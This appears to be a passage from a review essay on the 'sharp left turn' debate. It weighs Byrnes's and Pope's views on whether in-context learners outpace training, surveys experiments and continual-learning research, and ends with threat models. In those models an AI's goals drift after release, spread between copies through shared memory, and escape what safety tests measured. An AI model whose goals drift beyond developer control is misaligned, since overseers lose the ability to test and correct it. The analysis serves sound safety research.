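Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Besides producing ideas and passing them on, people have to select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

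Selection can rely on outside evidence or on a sense of whether an idea is plausible and consistent, which Byrnes calls discernment. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could improve at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins, which gave it perfect outside evidence. No such evidence exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes therefore rejects Pope's view that the amount of new data limits how far an AI can get beyond human knowledge. Discernment determines which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, and some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

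To replace the evolution analogy, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of drives, then leaves for 100,000 years. When Ev returns, the humans have ice cream, video games and contraception, none of which Ev had in mind. A human's learning during life stands for the AI's main training, so the danger comes from the main learner itself rather than from a second learner inside it. The main learner keeps learning without supervision and transforms its surroundings until its original drives lead to behaviour that nobody planned.

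This worry doesn't require in-context learning to be faster than learning through weights. Byrnes considers context far more limited than weight updates, and in 2025 saw no publicly available model that could select and accumulate ideas to a significant degree. Developers can also supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans. Byrnes accepts that this makes a big difference but doubts that people will stay involved in every step.

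Byrnes attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge the opposing view that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. People can object to an engineered plague without knowing how to make one. A model could likewise learn what humans want in situations that neither it nor they can yet bring about. Byrnes questions whether a preference learned this way would survive after the model's ideas and options had changed many times.

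In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language made for this purpose. Systems such as AlphaProof can therefore search for proofs and learn from the ones that pass. Byrnes accepts that AI can keep improving at mathematics this way, but he sees no equivalent in fields where nothing can check an answer automatically.

A long chain of new results from such a system would count against Byrnes's low opinion of context only if the weights stayed fixed during the work. If developers trained the model on intermediate results, weight updates would account for part of the success.

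### How much understanding fits in a context

Byrnes develops the case against context with a thought experiment in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). The experiment is to train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to solve hard problems that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

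The reason is that a transformer has limited depth. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first work out what a matrix is and how to multiply matrices, and it may run out of layers before it gets there. It can write notes, but it must interpret them with the same weights and the same number of layers. A human student also starts out confused, but the student's brain changes over weeks of study, so later readings start from a better understanding.

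Commenters on the essay dispute that written notes leave the model where it started. They argue that a model could work out one concept, write a clear explanation, and use it as a simpler starting point for the next. The key-value cache would then play much the same role as updated weights. They add that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Byrnes answers that a textbook already consists of such explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass.

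Another reply points to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026. In this method, a second network reads new material and produces a low-rank change to the model's weights, without the usual fine-tuning. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but the method weakens the assumption that weight updates must be slow.

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. The closest results are mixed. Gemini drew correct conclusions in context about 110 categories with nonsense names, so unfamiliar words alone don't prevent a model from reasoning. But the relations between the categories were ordinary, such as one category including another, and the model had learned these in pretraining. On tasks that required finding a new pattern in a long series of observations, most strong models eventually got worse as the context grew.

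Byrnes also argues that more context can't help if the right idea lies outside the possibilities that training prepared the model to consider. In the coin example, no number of flips could teach the inner learner about a fair coin. It is much harder to establish whether a large language model is limited in the same way, because it can combine familiar ideas in an enormous number of ways, and some combinations may amount to a new concept.

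### Four meanings of "outpace"

The claim that an inner learner outpaces its training can mean that it needs fewer examples on one task, gets better results when data are plentiful, handles tasks unlike those in training, or accumulates gains over time. The experiments support some of these claims much more strongly than others.

Inner learners often need fewer examples. Rabinowitz's LSTM needed about a thousandth as many as an ordinary network, TabPFN matched boosted trees with half the rows, and GEPA beat GRPO with a fraction of the attempts. The advantage is less reliable when weight updates start from the same pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation overtook in-context learning at 30 examples in the 9-billion-weight Gemma model, and fine-tuning learned the parity task far sooner than in-context learning did. Training the LSTM, however, took about as many examples as 4,000 separate runs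 of gradient descent. An inner learner can therefore learn a new task faster than gradient descent would without having outpaced the training that built it.

Weight updates usually do better when data are plentiful. Fine-tuning kept improving on Big-Bench Hard after in-context learning had levelled off, and reinforcement learning overtook GEPA by about 10 points. Joo and Klabjan's transformers fell further behind the optimal learner as the accuracy target rose. The main exception is tabular data, where in-context models keep their lead up to roughly 100,000 rows.

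Combining in-context learning with weight updates often gives the best results. Tiwari and colleagues report that learning in prompts and weights together consistently reached higher final performance than reinforcement learning alone, while the model's predictions shifted up to 70 percent less from those of the original model. Each method made up for weaknesses in the other, which doesn't fit the idea of a fast inner learner leaving a slow outer process behind.

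How far an inner learner can go beyond its training depends on what is new. Models infer more from facts given in context than from facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning, as the reversal curse shows, although training on written-out inferences closes much of that gap. Inner learners often fail when the task itself departs from the pattern of their training. Rabinowitz's LSTM ignored slow waves after training only on fast ones, RL² did poorly when the rewards moved from odd to even options, and tuned neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 on groups of rows unlike those it had to learn from. The transformers that Zisman and colleagues trained outperformed the best player in their data, but only on new versions of the same games.

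Soares's argument depends on an inner learner that can generalize much further than these experiments showed. None of them tested whether a model could master a field almost absent from its training.

The evidence that gains accumulate is the weakest. Shenfeld and colleagues' model learned three skills in turn and kept them all, and a model trained by Chen and colleagues learned to write better advice for databases it had not seen. But the advice GEPA collected on one set of command-line tasks hurt performance on new ones, and updating weights during exploration didn't make exploration faster. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether one gain makes the next one easier.

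Yet Pope explains human history mainly by the accumulation of knowledge across generations. A child can know more than its ancestors without having a more efficient brain, as long as earlier generations pass on what they learned. The most impressive results for in-context learning concern how few examples it needs, and they are the least relevant to whether a sharp left turn is likely.

### Outer training can speed up too

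The argument from evolution assumes that the outer process stays slow. Natural selection did, but developers can improve training itself. In Pope's example, OpenAI tuned GPT-4's training process on small models before the one large run, and could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Developers can therefore test changes to training using little computation, which natural selection could not do.

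AI systems could speed up training further by contributing to AI research, which is one of the two routes to a fast takeoff that Pope considers possible. An agent can use what it has read in its context to design an experiment, and developers can use the result to train the next model. Better inner learners would then speed up outer training rather than outpace it.

### Models that keep learning after release

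A model would accumulate much more of what it learns if it could keep learning after release. Researchers disagree sharply about whether this requires a breakthrough, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

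Part of the disagreement is about whether the weights have to change at all. Nathan Lambert argued on Interconnects in 2025 that they don't. Models already pick up subtle information from their context, and Lambert thought most people had never given them enough context. All of Lambert's posts would total about 500,000 tokens, which existing models could read at once. Lambert expected that better memory and more computing power would make this use of context look like continual learning, without any new learning algorithm.

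*Prosaic Continual Learning* also expects saved notes to become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But a growing memory helps only if the model can tell which parts of it matter. The paper gives the example of Kimi K2.5, which tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they have nothing to do with the task, while Claude ignores such irrelevant notes.

Byrnes remained sceptical in a February 2026 interview with Liron, the host of the podcast Doom Debates. Byrnes had underestimated the progress of language models, but still expected them to struggle in fields where no human has worked before. Doing well in those fields would, in Byrnes's view, require a different type of AI, one that learns more like a human brain.

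Even researchers who want to change the weights disagree about how close a solution is. Google's Nested Learning, presented in late 2025, uses some weights that change quickly in response to new information and others that change slowly to preserve old knowledge. Its lead author, Ali Behrouz, told an investor that it might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method probably only makes a model forget a little less. By Liu's demanding standard, a system should collect its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it faces, and learn without overwriting what it already knows.

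Success would complicate safety work, which mostly assumes a model stays the same after testing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan makes a related point about alignment training, where common methods based on human or AI feedback start from one fixed base model.

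*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers currently have the advantage of acting last, because a model's weights don't change after safety training and release. Continual learning would remove that advantage. A model's goals could then shift as developers lose control over what it generalizes from new experience, or as it reasons about its goals and revises them. Goals could also spread between copies of a model through shared memory.

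Models can share memory without any change to their weights. GEPA's prompts already carry useful advice from one model to another, although those experiments tested skills, not goals. A safety test that starts with an empty context may therefore fail to predict how a model with the same weights behaves after months of saving notes. A model could drift away from its tested behaviour through many small additions to its memory, as well as through the single sudden jump usually meant by the sharp left turn.
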